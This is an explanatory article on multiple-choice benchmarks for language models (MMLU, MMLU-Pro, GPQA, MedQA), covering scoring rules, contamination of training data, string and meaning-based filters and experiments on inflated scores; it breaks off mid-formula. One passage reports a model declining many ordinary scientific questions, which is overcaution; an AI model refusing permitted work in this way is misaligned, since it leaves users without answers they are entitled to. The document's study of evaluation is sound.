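# Contamination and gaming of multiple-choice benchmarks for language models, and what the scores say about real use

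## How does a multiple-choice benchmark score a language model?

A language model is a computer program that takes some text and computes how probable each possible next piece of text is. It writes by choosing one piece after another. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Developers and independent testers compare models on benchmarks, which Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) calls the field's "standardized tests." Many of the best-known benchmarks are multiple-choice. Each is a fixed set of questions with listed options, and an answer key marks one option per question as correct. The score is the percentage of questions on which the model picks that option. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt remarks in an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems that company heads recite these scores to shareholders. It is natural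 to read the scores as a forecast of how well a model will serve its users.

The question below is a lightly reworded one from *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020) by Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, the paper that introduced the test known as MMLU:

> How many whole numbers are there from 25 to 100, counting both ends?
> (A) 75  (B) 76  (C) 22  (D) 23

The answer is B. Test writers call the wrong options distractors, and A is a good one because a test-taker who subtracts 25 from 100 and forgets to add one will get it.

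### Four widely used tests

Students collected MMLU's questions by hand from free online sources, including practice questions for the Graduate Record Examination and the US medical licensing exam. The subjects range from elementary mathematics to professional law. In 2020 the largest version of OpenAI's GPT-3 answered 43.9% of the questions correctly, while its three smaller versions scored near the 25% expected from random guessing. Crowd workers without special training scored 34.5%. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated expert accuracy at about 89.8%, based partly on educated guesses.

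By 2024 the leading models scored 86 to 87% on MMLU, so Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) built a harder version, *MMLU-Pro*, to separate them again. They removed 5,886 MMLU questions that more than four of eight small models answered correctly, and added harder problems from a science website and two existing collections of university-level problems. GPT-4-Turbo then wrote extra distractors to bring each question up to ten options, and human experts removed any that were actually correct. GPT-4o, the strongest model they tested, scored 87.4% on MMLU and 72.6% on the new test.

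GPQA, short for "Google-Proof Q&A", is difficult because specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote its questions. Skilled and motivated non-experts with ample resources answered only 34% correctly, according to the survey *AI Benchmarks and Datasets for LLM Evaluation* (2024). Developers usually report scores on GPQA Diamond, a subset of questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. The leaderboard page *GPQA Diamond* (2026) lists a score of 69.7% for PhD-level experts.

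MedQA comes from medical licensing exams in the United States, mainland China and Taiwan. Jin, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *What Disease does this Patient Have?*, collected real and mock exam questions that were free online. For the American and mainland Chinese exams, they deleted one wrong option per question at random, leaving four options. Many questions describe a patient in a paragraph and ask for the most probable diagnosis or the best treatment. One describes a 27-year-old man with painful urination, gives his travel and sexual history, vital signs and urine results, and offers four possible causes. The best system of 2020 answered 36.7% of the English questions correctly.

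| Benchmark | Subjects | Questions | Options | Score from blind guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 57, from school to professional level | 15,908 (14,079 in the test set) | 4 | 25% |
| MMLU-Pro | 14 broad disciplines | 12,032 | 10 for 83% of questions, fewer for the rest | about 11% |
| GPQA | biology, physics, chemistry | 448 (198 in Diamond) | 4 | 25% |
| MedQA, English part | medicine | 12,723 (1,273 in the test set) | 4 | 25% |

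### From the model's output to a score

A language model produces probabilities and text, so a tester needs a rule to turn either one into an answer choice. Three rules are common.

The oldest scoring method for MMLU compares the probabilities of the option letters. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-3 a line introducing multiple-choice questions on a subject, up to five sample questions with their answers, then the real question and the word "Answer:". The model then assigns a probability to every possible next token (a token is a word or a fragment of one). The tester looks up the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D" and counts the highest as the model's choice, so the method always produces an answer even though the model writes nothing. If B gets 0.5 and A gets 0.2, for example, the tester records B.

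A tester can also leave out the letters and compare the full texts of the options. For each option, the tester computes the probability that the model would continue the question with that exact wording. An option made of tokens t₁, t₂, …, tₙ has the probability p(t₁ | question) × p(t₂ | question, t₁) × … × p(tₙ | question, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁). Each factor is below one, so longer options tend to get lower probabilities whether or not they are true. To correct for this, testers often divide the logarithm of the product by the option's length. Comparing full texts suits models that have only learned to continue text and have little practice with lettered lists.

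Evaluators usually let current models reason in writing, then extract an answer letter from the output. Wang and colleagues search for "answer is" followed by a letter, then try a second pattern. If both searches fail, they pick an option at random. The *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025), from the developer Liquid AI, lists six patterns in order of priority for the same benchmark, plus an exception to prevent a line beginning "A: Let's think step by step" from being read as answer A.

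These choices affect the score. Reasoning before answering raised GPT-4o's score on MMLU-Pro by 19 percentage points, but Wang and colleagues found that it lowered scores on the original MMLU, which relies more on recall. They also tried 24 wordings of the prompt, which shifted scores by 4 to 5 points on MMLU and about 2 on MMLU-Pro. The order of the answer options can also change the score.

How refusals are counted can affect the score far more than any of this. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 has safeguards that make it decline many scientific questions. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports a score of 93.18% on GPQA Diamond when the tester Vals AI passed the refused questions to another Anthropic model, and 55.56% when refusals counted as failures. The higher score measures two models together, while the lower one depends on both the model's knowledge of science and its willingness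 to answer. Neither is wrong, but a reader who sees only one score will not know which of these it measures.

Still, multiple choice is much easier to grade than the alternatives. Hendrycks and colleagues considered testing what models write but decided against it because free text is "notoriously difficult to evaluate". Chandak, Goel and colleagues explain in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) that most questions have many correct answers in different wordings, and no list can cover them all. Listing the options leaves only one right answer, so a grader just compares letters. Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues observe in *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) that this costs little, requires no judge and gives an exact result. Schools adopted the format for much the same reasons. The American educator Frederick J. Kelly, who usually gets the credit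 for inventing it, published a reading test in 1916 that teachers could mark quickly and without using their own judgment.

### What guessing adds

A test-taker who knows nothing still gets a quarter of four-option questions right on average. Suppose a model knows a share K of the answers and guesses blindly among m options on the rest. Its expected score is

S = K + (1 − K)/m.

A model that knows 60% of the answers and guesses the rest at random scores 0.60 + 0.40/4 = 70% on average with four options, and 64% with ten. The share of answers known, K, can also be estimated from the score S and the number of options m, as K = (mS − 1)/(m − 1). GPT-3's 43.9% on MMLU then corresponds to knowing about 25% of the answers, and the non-experts' 34% on GPQA to about 12%. The correction is small at high scores, so 96% on a four-option test corresponds to knowing just under 95% of the answers.

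The formula relies on the strong assumption of blind guessing, so its estimate of K can be wrong in either direction. If a model can rule out two of the four options on every question it does not know, it will score 80% in the example above with the same 60% of real knowledge, and the formula will overestimate K. A well-made distractor has the opposite effect because people and models that hold a particular false belief choose it more often than chance. The formula is best used as a first correction for weak and middling scores.

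### Where the scores stand in late 2026

GPQA Diamond is the only one of the four tests that the leading developers still reported in 2026. OpenAI's September announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, has a table of results that gives 96.0% for GPT-6 Astra, 95.3% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, and between 92.6% and 93.7% for three Claude models from Anthropic. The table omits MMLU, MMLU-Pro and MedQA. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, a technical document released with the models, also leaves MMLU-Pro and MedQA out of its capability results and includes MMLU only in a multilingual version. For medicine, both companies now use HealthBench, which grades written answers to health questions. The best score in OpenAI's table on HealthBench's professional edition is 63.4%, so models still have room to improve.

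GPQA Diamond is falling out of use. According to R&D World, Anthropic calls it saturated, meaning that scores are too close to the top to separate good models from better ones, and plans to stop reporting it. The independent tester Artificial Analysis (2026) removed it from its overall index on September 4 for the same reason, and doubled the weight of tests whose questions or solutions it keeps private. The set has 198 questions, so the full range of scores in OpenAI's table, from 92.6% to 96.0%, is a difference of about seven questions. Answer keys also contain some errors, so the highest achievable score may be slightly below 100%.

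Figures for the other tests are more scattered. The Hacker News user be7a, in *System Card* (2026), listed scores from Anthropic's documentation in April, with three leading models between 91% and 94% on multilingual MMLU. Eltahir and colleagues measured 89.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash on a selection of MMLU-Pro questions when it had to answer without reasoning first. Also without reasoning, it scored 88.7% on their GPQA questions, compared with 95.3% in OpenAI's table, where each figure is the best result at any level of reasoning effort. The two sets of questions may not match exactly, so the gap is only a rough measure of what reasoning adds.

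### From a score to a useful answer

Interpreting a score of 90% or more requires knowing what the model was trained on. Developers train a model in stages. In pretraining, the model processes an enormous amount of text, mostly from the web and books, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers so that it predicts the next token better. Fine-tuning continues this on a much smaller set of chosen examples, such as questions paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a person or a program rates them, and the procedure makes highly rated kinds of answers more likely.

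Test questions must stay out of all three stages. A model that has already seen a question with its answer may repeat the answer, and its success then gives no evidence about questions it has not seen. Hardt describes machine learning as resting on this rule: researchers split their data in two, do whatever they like with the training part, and rank models on the test part. Jin and colleagues divided MedQA this way, with 10,178 of the English questions for training, 1,272 for checking progress during development and 1,273 for the final test. The rule was easy to keep when researchers controlled both parts of the data. But models now train on vast crawls of the web, and Hardt points out that the person running the test neither knows nor controls what a model saw there.

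Suppose someone reads that a model scores 90% on MedQA and decides to ask it about a pain in their side. Getting from that score to the conclusion that the model will answer their questions well takes four steps.

1. **The questions were new to the model.** If MedQA's questions or answers were in its training data, in the original wording or another, the benchmark suffers from contamination. Some of the 90% may then be memory of those particular questions.

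2. **Choosing the right option shows that the model knows the answer.** Chandak and colleagues stress that picking the correct answer from a list is a different task from producing one. The exam supplies the correct diagnosis along with three wrong ones, and the person with the pain supplies no list at all.

3. **The questions resemble what users ask.** An item in MedQA gives the patient's age, history and test results, and it has one best answer. People with a pain in their side mention what occurs to them, often have no test results, and may mainly want to know whether they can wait until Monday.

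4. **What the model does alone carries over to a person using it.** On the exam the model's choice is the end of the matter. In use, somebody has to describe the problem, understand the reply, decide whether to believe it and then do something.

A failure at any of the four can leave the person worse served than the 90% suggests. The claim that a model scoring 90% is better than one scoring 80% is more modest, and it can hold despite contamination or easy options as long as these raise all scores by about the same amount. Hardt finds good support for such claims in image recognition benchmarks from the 2010s. Accuracy figures did not carry over between sets of images, but the ranking of models mostly did. He is less confident about language models because they differ in how much material resembling the test they have trained on. A worse model may rank higher because it "simply crammed better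 for the test".

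## How do benchmark questions get into training data?

Benchmark questions can end up in training data without any intent to cheat. Developers gather training text from the web in bulk, and the web contains many exam questions.

### Routes into the training data

Many test questions were online before the benchmark existed. Students assembled MMLU from free practice exams, and the original pages can stay online after the questions are copied. In *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a search engine for enormous text collections and used it to look for benchmark questions. They found an MMLU question about extending a company's credit period on a web page with the same four options and "Ans: A" underneath. *Gaperon* (2025), a technical report on a family of French and English language models, identifies an educational website that carries a substantial part of MMLU's electrical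 engineering questions, with answers and explanations. The site's content is in DCLM, a large public collection of filtered web text that the Allen Institute for AI used to train its model OLMo 2.

After a benchmark is published, researchers and others copy its questions into new datasets, blog posts and papers. Xu and colleagues traced most of the matches for GSM8K, a set of school math problems, to a dataset on the sharing site Hugging Face, whose makers had put errors into the solutions of GSM8K problems to test whether models could spot them. A blog post about GPQA printed one of its chemistry questions, and a research paper printed an item from the multiple-choice test OpenbookQA to illustrate its method. Song, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education*, also list discussions of test items and fragments of solutions as sources, but don't estimate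 how common they are.

Benchmark questions also enter through fine-tuning data, since some requests in instruction-tuning sets closely resemble test questions. One MMLU question is "What type of meat is on a traditional Reuben sandwich?" In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) found nearly the same question in FLAN, an instruction-tuning collection, right after a passage that lists the sandwich's ingredients.

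Models now write much of this material. A model that has seen a benchmark may produce something close to the test items even though nobody copied them. Yang and colleagues examined CodeAlpaca, a set of 20,000 programming exercises written by an OpenAI model, and found that it contained reworded versions of 21 of HumanEval's 164 coding problems. This does not prove that the OpenAI model had memorized HumanEval. One of the matches asks for the sum of the numbers from 1 to n, which anyone writing beginners' exercises might come up with.

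The way developers select web pages then makes leaked questions more common in the training data. Developers typically score pages with a classifier, a small program trained to recognize good text, and keep only the highest-scoring ones. *Gaperon* mixed 35 benchmark items, including 15 from MMLU and 10 from GPQA, into about 100,000 web documents and ranked them all with four such classifiers. The DCLM classifier put every MMLU item in the top 5%. A developer who kept only that 5% would keep all of the MMLU items, so their share of the training data would rise about twentyfold. This is probably because the DCLM classifier was trained to favor example instructions and popular posts from a Reddit forum for simple explanations, which look a lot like solved exam questions. A classifier trained on a broader idea of quality did not favor the test items much.

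### With or without the answer

A leaked question undermines a benchmark more if the answer appears next to it. A model whose training data includes the question but not the answer cannot have memorized the answer, though it may still have learned something useful from the surrounding text.

Xu and colleagues used a language model to sort all the matches they found across 24 benchmarks. In DCLM, 82.6% of the matched items appeared with the correct answer in the same form as in the benchmark. Another 2.1% had the answer in different words, and 10.9% had only the question. In a January 2025 web crawl, 30.2% had only the question. A few matches were false alarms, such as the test question "Where do you buy vegetables?", which matched a page of unrelated dialogue.

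### Filters that match strings

Developers try to remove test items before training, usually by looking for stretches of text that also occur in the benchmark. OpenAI's rule for GPT-3 was to treat an overlap of 13 consecutive words as contamination. For GPT-4 it used an overlap of 50 characters. Such filters are fast and simple, and they catch plain copies. Take the counting question from the previous section:

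> How many whole numbers are there from 25 to 100, counting both ends?

It has exactly 13 words and 68 characters, so a copy in the training data would trigger both rules. Now suppose that the training data contains this instead:

> If you start at 25 and stop at 100, including both numbers, how many integers have you counted? Answer: 76.

The longest run of words the two items share is "how many", and the longest run of characters is nine. Both filters let the second item through, even though a model that learns it has learned the answer to the first.

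Yang and colleagues tested this by having a language model reword or translate real MMLU questions. A filter for 10 shared words caught none of the new versions, partly because the researchers had told the model to avoid long repeated phrases. The Reuben sandwich question shows that such filters can also fail when nobody is trying to evade them.

Counting shorter overlaps as matches causes the opposite problem. Many MMLU questions in abstract algebra give two statements and offer the options "True, True", "False, False", "True, False" and "False, True". Including the letters A to D, these options form a run of 12 words, so a 10-word filter treats two different questions as copies.

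### How many questions have leaked

In 2024, when MMLU was a standard test for new models, Li, Guo and colleagues searched the web for questions from six multiple-choice benchmarks and then tested over 15 models, including Llama 2 and Mistral (*An Open-Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models*). They joined each question to its correct answer, searched Bing for the combined text, and checked whether the pages it found were also in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that supplies much of the training text for many models. They counted a question as contaminated if a page had nearly the same words in nearly the same order.

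Contamination rates ranged from 1.1% for Winogrande, whose makers wrote the questions from scratch, to 45.8% for C-Eval, a collection of Chinese exam questions. The rate for MMLU was 29.1% (24.3% with the answer and 4.8% without). Models did up to 14% better on contaminated questions than on clean ones in C-Eval and up to 7% better in HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, but the difference on MMLU was small. These comparisons don't show how much the leaks helped, because the questions that circulate online may be easier.

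Later searches used other text and other rules. The most recent, in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026), looked up nine MMLU questions from each of the 57 subjects with a web search tool. The estimates for MMLU differ widely:

| Search | Text searched | What counted as a match | MMLU questions found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | web pages up to October 2023 | close match, small changes allowed | 29.1% |
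| Xu and colleagues | DCLM, text up to 2022 | at least 80% of the question's 50-character stretches | 27.7% |
| Xu and colleagues | web crawl of January 2025 | same | 13.5% |
| *Gaperon* | training data of OLMo 1 | whole question, exact | 1% |
| *Gaperon* | training data of OLMo 2 | whole question, exact | 24% |
| *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* | top five web search results | over 30% of the question's 8-word runs, plus the exact answer | 13.8% |

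The two web searches show only that a question was available to developers. The other four rows come from text collections that people can inspect, and OLMo 1 and OLMo 2 were trained on theirs. The increase in matches from OLMo 1 to OLMo 2 is consistent with the classifier experiment, since OLMo 2's data had passed through the classifier that ranked MMLU items highly. Some matches are not evidence of contamination, because a question such as "Which of the following statements is true?" is very common. But exact searches miss copies with slightly different formatting, and all the searches can miss thorough rewordings.

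A leak can look negligible or serious depending on what one counts. *FLUX* (2026), which describes a method for preparing training data, reports a filter run over 62 million documents. Only 243 of them overlapped with any of nine benchmarks, about four in a million, and the team calls this negligible relative to the size of the collection. But 117 of those documents accounted for 322 matched items from MMLU. For judging a score, the number of test questions covered matters more than the share of documents, and a single quiz page can cover dozens. (The team removed the documents before training.)

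GPQA has leaked far less. Xu and colleagues found none of its 448 questions in DCLM, but that collection ends in 2022, before GPQA came out. They found four of the questions in one web crawl from early 2025 and nine in another. Specialists wrote the questions specifically for GPQA, so they were not already online in old exams. MMLU-Pro reuses many of MMLU's questions and so inherited some of its exposure, with 16.2% of MMLU-Pro's questions found in DCLM. The low GPQA figures suggest that few verbatim copies were on the open web by early 2025, but they do not cover reworded questions or the private datasets that companies use for fine-tuning.

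### Searching Olmo 3 for reworded questions

A search for reworded items has to compare meanings. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) did this with the public training data of Olmo 3, a later model from the Allen Institute for AI. They looked for semantic duplicates, which are training items that differ in wording from a test item but teach what is needed to solve it. Two of their main targets were the coding tests MBPP (short Python tasks for beginners) and CodeForces (problems from programming competitions).

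The team first converted the training text into embeddings. An embedding is a long list of numbers that a neural network computes for a piece of text, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They embedded all the data from the later training stages and a random 1% of the pretraining data, about 260 gigabytes in total. For each test item with embedding a and each training item with embedding b, they then computed the cosine similarity,

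(a · b) / (|a| |b|),

which is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and near 0 when they have little in common. High similarity alone does not make a duplicate, so Google's Gemini 3 Flash then compared test items with candidates from the most similar 0.1% of the training items, up to 100 per test item from each of five datasets. The larger Gemini 3 Pro rechecked the pairs that the first model had accepted.

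Every MBPP task had at least one semantic duplicate, as did 75.9% of the CodeForces problems. These percentages depend on how many candidates the judge checks, because one accepted candidate is enough to count an item. With 100 candidates per item, a judge that wrongly accepted 5% of them would flag more than 99% of the test items (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰) even if none had a duplicate. The second check guards against this. When the team compared the first judge with their own labels on 190 pairs, it accepted at most 5.5% of the non-duplicates. It also missed 30.4% of the CodeForces pairs in which the test problem was a special case of the training problem. A stricter count that considers only the closest match for each item gives about 90% for MBPP and 28% for CodeForces.

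The definition of a duplicate includes problems that look different but can be solved the same way. These make up 63% of the CodeForces pairs and 43% of the MBPP pairs. One MBPP task is to find the largest difference between the number of 0s and the number of 1s in any stretch of a binary string. Its duplicate is to find the largest sum of any stretch of a list of numbers. The first problem becomes the second if each 0 counts as +1 and each 1 as −1.

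Whether this should count against a model is debatable. A programmer who learned the method from one problem and recognized it in the other would deserve credit. Spiesberger and colleagues acknowledge the related objection that developers may reasonably try to cover all common tasks in training, and that the models are useful even if they generalize only narrowly. They answer that people should then stop reading the scores as evidence about unfamiliar problems. In their fine-tuning experiments, the gains from duplicates were mostly limited to the benchmark.

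Contamination is even harder to define for a test of knowledge. Yang and colleagues count a definition of "nuclear family" in an instruction-tuning set as a reworded MMLU item, because MMLU has a question on what the term means. But sociology students are expected to have read such a definition before an exam. Taken far enough, this standard would make every medical textbook a source of contamination for MedQA.

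The Olmo 3 search did not cover MMLU or GPQA. The nearest equivalent for MMLU is a search by Yang and colleagues, who also combined embeddings with a language model as judge. They found reworded versions of about 0.5% of the MMLU test questions in each of two instruction-tuning sets. The true share is probably higher even in those sets, because they checked only the closest training item for each question. They also searched far less text than the Olmo 3 search covered, and none of it was pretraining data.

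The clearest case in the Olmo 3 data is ZebraLogic, a test of 1,000 logic puzzles. At least 49.5% of the puzzles appeared word for word in the data for reinforcement learning. The model's ZebraLogic score rose from 28.4% to 32.9% during reinforcement learning, and Spiesberger and colleagues think the copied puzzles are the likely reason. The Olmo team has since fixed the error.

They also ran published filters on the semantic duplicates they had found:

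| Filter | CodeForces duplicates removed | MBPP duplicates removed |
|---|---|---|
| 50 shared characters (GPT-4) | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| 13 shared words (GPT-3) | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| Olmo 3's procedure | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| Claude Opus 4.5's procedure | 0.78% | 0.04% |
| All methods tested, combined | 10.87% | 0.57% |

The test may somewhat underrate the filters. The Olmo team had already filtered its data, so the easiest duplicates may have been gone before the search began. A filter that compares wording also can't be expected to link two problems that share only a method. Still, the results leave little doubt that a developer can run a standard filter in good faith and keep most of the reworded material in the training data.

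### What developers of closed models disclose

A search like this requires access to the training data. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI keep theirs private, so outsiders must rely on what the companies publish or on indirect tests of the finished model.

Spiesberger and colleagues surveyed the technical documents for nine models. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, describes exact matching and a search for overlapping runs of 20 words or tokens. DeepSeek used runs of 10 for its R1 model, and Alibaba used 13 for its Qwen models. All the methods that the documents specify match text. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 also mentions a filter based on meaning but does not explain how it works. Documents for newer models often leave the subject out or refer to an older release.

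Companies have been even more selective in reporting how much contamination they found. Li and colleagues point out that OpenAI's contamination study for GPT-4 covered the pretraining data but not the fine-tuning data. Such a check would have missed the ZebraLogic puzzles in Olmo 3's training data. Meta tested Llama 2 on more than 20 benchmarks but published contamination figures for only two. One was MMLU, where it classed over 16% of the questions as contaminated.

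Developers also have a reason not to filter at all. The *Gaperon* team considered removing benchmark questions from its data but decided against it, because it would be comparing its models with others whose developers had not filtered thoroughly. The team analyzes this as a game between competing developers. A developer who cleans the data loses points and gains nothing as long as buyers and researchers care more about benchmark scores than about the quality of a model's writing, and mild contamination is hard to prove.

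## How much does seeing the questions in training raise a score?

To measure how much leaked questions raise a score, researchers deliberately put a random selection of test questions into a model's training data and compare its accuracy on those with its accuracy on the rest. Because the selection is random, the two groups are about equally hard, and a difference in accuracy reflects the exposure. Counting questions that leaked by accident doesn't measure this effect. Comparing accuracy on them with accuracy on clean questions doesn't isolate it either, since the leaked questions may be easier.

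### Seven benchmarks, leaked on purpose

Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, pooled questions from seven multiple-choice benchmarks. MMLU supplied about a fifth of them, and most of the rest came from tests of everyday reasoning such as HellaSwag, PiQA and WinoGrande. The researchers kept 10,000 questions out of training. They inserted the others, each with its correct answer, at random points in a large collection of web text, repeating some questions 4 times and others 12, 36 or 144 times. They then trained language models from scratch on this text.

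Benchmarks often contain near-copies of their own questions, which could have spoiled the comparison. PiQA, for example, has two questions about how to close a cabinet, with the answers "push the door shut" and "shut the door". If one were used in training, the other would no longer be a clean held-out question. The team removed thousands of these near-copies, then checked for remaining spillover by testing a heavily contaminated model and a clean one on the held-out questions. The models scored 42.2% and 41.9% respectively, so any spillover was too small to detect.

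The models had between 124 million and 1.6 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Each was trained on about 20 tokens of text per parameter. This is roughly the compute-optimal amount, meaning the ratio that gives the best model for a fixed computing budget. (Researchers also call it the Chinchilla amount, after the model that made it well known.)

| Parameters | Held-out questions | Seen 4 times | Seen 12 times | Seen 36 times | Seen 144 times |
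|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2% | 48.1% | 56.9% | 80.7% | 96.5% |
| 350 million | 44.7% | 55.7% | 69.9% | 89.2% | 95.5% |
| 774 million | 49.2% | 64.8% | 81.3% | 93.0% | 96.1% |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1% | 67.6% | 82.3% | 91.9% | 95.4% |

After four exposures to the questions in training, the largest model correctly answered about a third of those it would otherwise have missed. After 144 exposures, that share was about nine tenths.

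The larger models in this table also had more training text, so the team ran further experiments to separate the effects of model size and amount of text. When every model trained on 7 billion tokens, seeing the questions four times raised the smallest model's score by 5 points and the largest model's by 20. More training text weakened the effect in a model with 124 million parameters. Seeing the questions twelve times added 18 points when that model had twice the compute-optimal amount of text, but made no detectable difference when it had 15 times that amount.

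The effect of a single exposure is harder to measure because in early trials it often changed accuracy by one or two points, within the margin of error. From the 15-point gain after four exposures, Bordt and colleagues infer that one exposure could add as much as 3 points for the model with 774 million parameters. A single copy of each of 10,000 questions makes up only about 0.003% of that model's training text.

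### From leaked questions to an inflated score

These figures show how far a partial leak would raise a whole score. If a share c of the questions leaked, and the model's accuracy is a₁ on leaked questions and a₀ on clean ones, the score rises by

c × (a₁ − a₀).

Suppose a fifth of a test appeared four times in the training data of the 1.6-billion-parameter model. The model's score would rise by 0.2 × (67.6 − 52.1), or about 3 points, from 52.1% to 55.2%. If the same fifth appeared 144 times, the score would rise by nearly 9 points.

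In real cases, nobody knows a₁ − a₀ for the model in question. *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data* (2026) proposes that developers measure it by inserting some test questions into the training data at known rates, then use the rise in accuracy on those questions to correct the score. The paper simulates this with 500-question tests in which 30% of the questions are contaminated. It uses pairs of models from *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025), which were trained on the same text with and without inserted material, including test questions repeated up to 256 times. The method would help only with future models whose developers cooperated.

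### Forgetting

After a model trains on a question, later training steps adjust the same parameters to fit other text, and the effect of the question fades. Researchers call this forgetting.

Bordt and colleagues measured how fast the advantage from seeing the questions fades in their smallest model. They trained it on 15 portions of text, each the compute-optimal amount for that model (about 2.5 billion tokens), and inserted the questions only in the second portion. One portion later, the model still did better on all the inserted questions than on the held-out ones. After five more portions, it had no detectable advantage even on the questions repeated 144 times. But when the later training repeated the same 100 million tokens instead of using new text, part of the advantage remained.

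They then tried a larger model, the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo-7B, which has nearly 7 billion parameters. Starting from a partly trained version, they inserted the questions from four benchmarks four times each, and accuracy on those benchmarks rose by 17 points on average. They then continued with ordinary training text for 13% of the remaining training time, and 87% of the gain disappeared. About 2 points remained on HellaSwag and PiQA, with no significant gain left on WinoGrande or ARC-Easy. OLMo-7B had 5.9 times as many parameters as a smaller version of the model, and it needed 5.9 times as many tokens to forget as much.

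Part of the forgetting comes from weight decay, a standard technique that shrinks every parameter slightly at each training step. Let γᵢ be the learning rate at step i, which sets how large the adjustments are, and λ the strength of the weight decay. The direct contribution of an earlier step s to the parameters after step t is then multiplied by

(1 − γₛ₊₁λ) × (1 − γₛ₊₂λ) × … × (1 − γₜλ).

For example, with a constant learning rate of 0.0003 and a weight decay of 0.1, each factor is 0.99997. After 100,000 steps the product is about 0.05, so about 5% of the original contribution is left. In the experiments with the smallest model, forgetting was faster than this formula predicts, and the model also forgot a good deal without weight decay.

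The formula needs only the training settings, so Bordt and colleagues could apply it to models they could not afford to train. They estimate that by the end of training, OLMo-7B had probably forgotten the first 40% of its training data and Meta's Llama 3 405B the first 10%. They call this a heuristic because early text also affects the course of later training. The Llama 3 405B estimate is only mildly reassuring because it does not rule out lasting effects from the other 90% of the data.

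In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) repeated the contamination experiment with a newer type of model that had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on 210 billion tokens, seven times the compute-optimal amount. When they spread the questions throughout training, four exposures raised the score by about 1 point and 144 exposures raised it by 19. The earlier model, which was nearly the same size but was trained on about a seventh as much text, had gained about 16 points from four exposures and 43 from 144.

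They also inserted a separate group of questions early in training, and here the replication differed from the original. The questions repeated 144 times still had a statistically significant advantage after the model had trained on five more compute-optimal portions of text. Bordt and Pawelczyk conclude that a model may never entirely forget heavy contamination. But the questions repeated four times also kept a significant advantage, while those repeated an intermediate number of times did not. Forgetting cannot explain that pattern, and they suspect the groups of questions differed from the start. If so, the result for 144 repeats is also less certain.

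### Early and late leaks

Because models forget, a leak late in training should matter more than an early one, and the experiments mostly support this. Bordt and colleagues found the smallest gains on questions that the model had seen mainly early in training. Wei and colleagues trained six 1-billion-parameter models, inserting text at different points in training, and found that a model can forget text it does not keep encountering. They therefore advise developers to put sensitive material early in training.

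Still, Bordt and colleagues saw the largest gains on questions spread evenly through training, not on those concentrated near the end. Leaks from the web are probably spread evenly too, because copies of a popular question appear on many unrelated pages and developers usually shuffle their data.

An early leak can also leave traces that an immediate test misses. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) trained four existing models, with 0.5 to 4 billion parameters, on 25 billion more tokens. The first 2 billion of those tokens included five copies each of GSM8K (school math problems) and MBPP (Python tasks). Accuracy jumped when the tests appeared in training, then fell to about the level of models trained without the leak.

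Kocyigit and Yildirim then fine-tuned the contaminated and clean models on the same benchmarks' official practice questions, which included no test questions. The gap reopened to more than 2 points in nearly every case, and to 4 points in one. Reinforcement learning had a similar effect. The contaminated models led only on the leaked tests after fine-tuning, but after reinforcement learning they also had a smaller lead on two related tests that had not leaked, so part of that gain may have been real skill.

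These gaps are small, and the error bars do not account for chance differences between training runs. The models also had less training in which to forget the leaked questions than those in the experiments of Bordt and colleagues. Even the smallest model received only about 2.3 times its compute-optimal amount of text after the leak, well short of five times. Still, the finding means that a developer who sees no inflation after pretraining should check again after fine-tuning.

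### Why a full solution is harder to recall

In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment with MATH, a test of 5,000 competition problems. MATH has no answer options, so the model must write a solution, and a program checks the final answer. The team trained separate models of 34 to 344 million parameters on text containing 0 to 3,162 copies of the whole test.

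Accuracy on MATH stayed near the baseline up to about 10 copies of the test and jumped to its ceiling at around 100. By contrast, a model almost the same size as the largest one here had gained 11 points on the multiple-choice questions from four exposures and 25 from twelve. An accidental leak is unlikely to reach 100 copies of MATH, which make up about 2% of the training text for the 344-million-parameter model.

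The models had memorized the wording of the problems and learned no usable mathematics from it. Schaeffer and colleagues tested them on two altered versions of the problems, one reworded with the same numbers and one with new numbers in the same wording. Models that had seen up to 316 copies of the originals in training solved essentially none of the problems in either version.

A weak memory of a question helps much more when the test is multiple-choice, because the model only has to rate the correct option above a few others. Suppose that a model that hadn't seen the question would give the correct option a probability of 30% and a wrong option 35%. If seeing the question in training shifts these to 34% and 33%, the model answers correctly instead. This can happen whether the tester compares single letters or, as Bordt and colleagues did, the full texts of the options.

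To recite a memorized solution, a model has to get a long series of tokens right. If it had a 99% chance of getting each token right, it would complete a 15-token solution, the length of the shortest in MATH, 86% of the time (0.99¹⁵), but a 400-token solution only about 2% of the time (0.99⁴⁰⁰). After a mistake, it would have to work out the rest itself, which these small models cannot do.

In reality the probability is not constant, because the more of a memorized text a model has written, the easier it is to continue. Schaeffer and colleagues measured this with the loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct next token. At token t they found a loss of roughly

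E + A × t^(−α),

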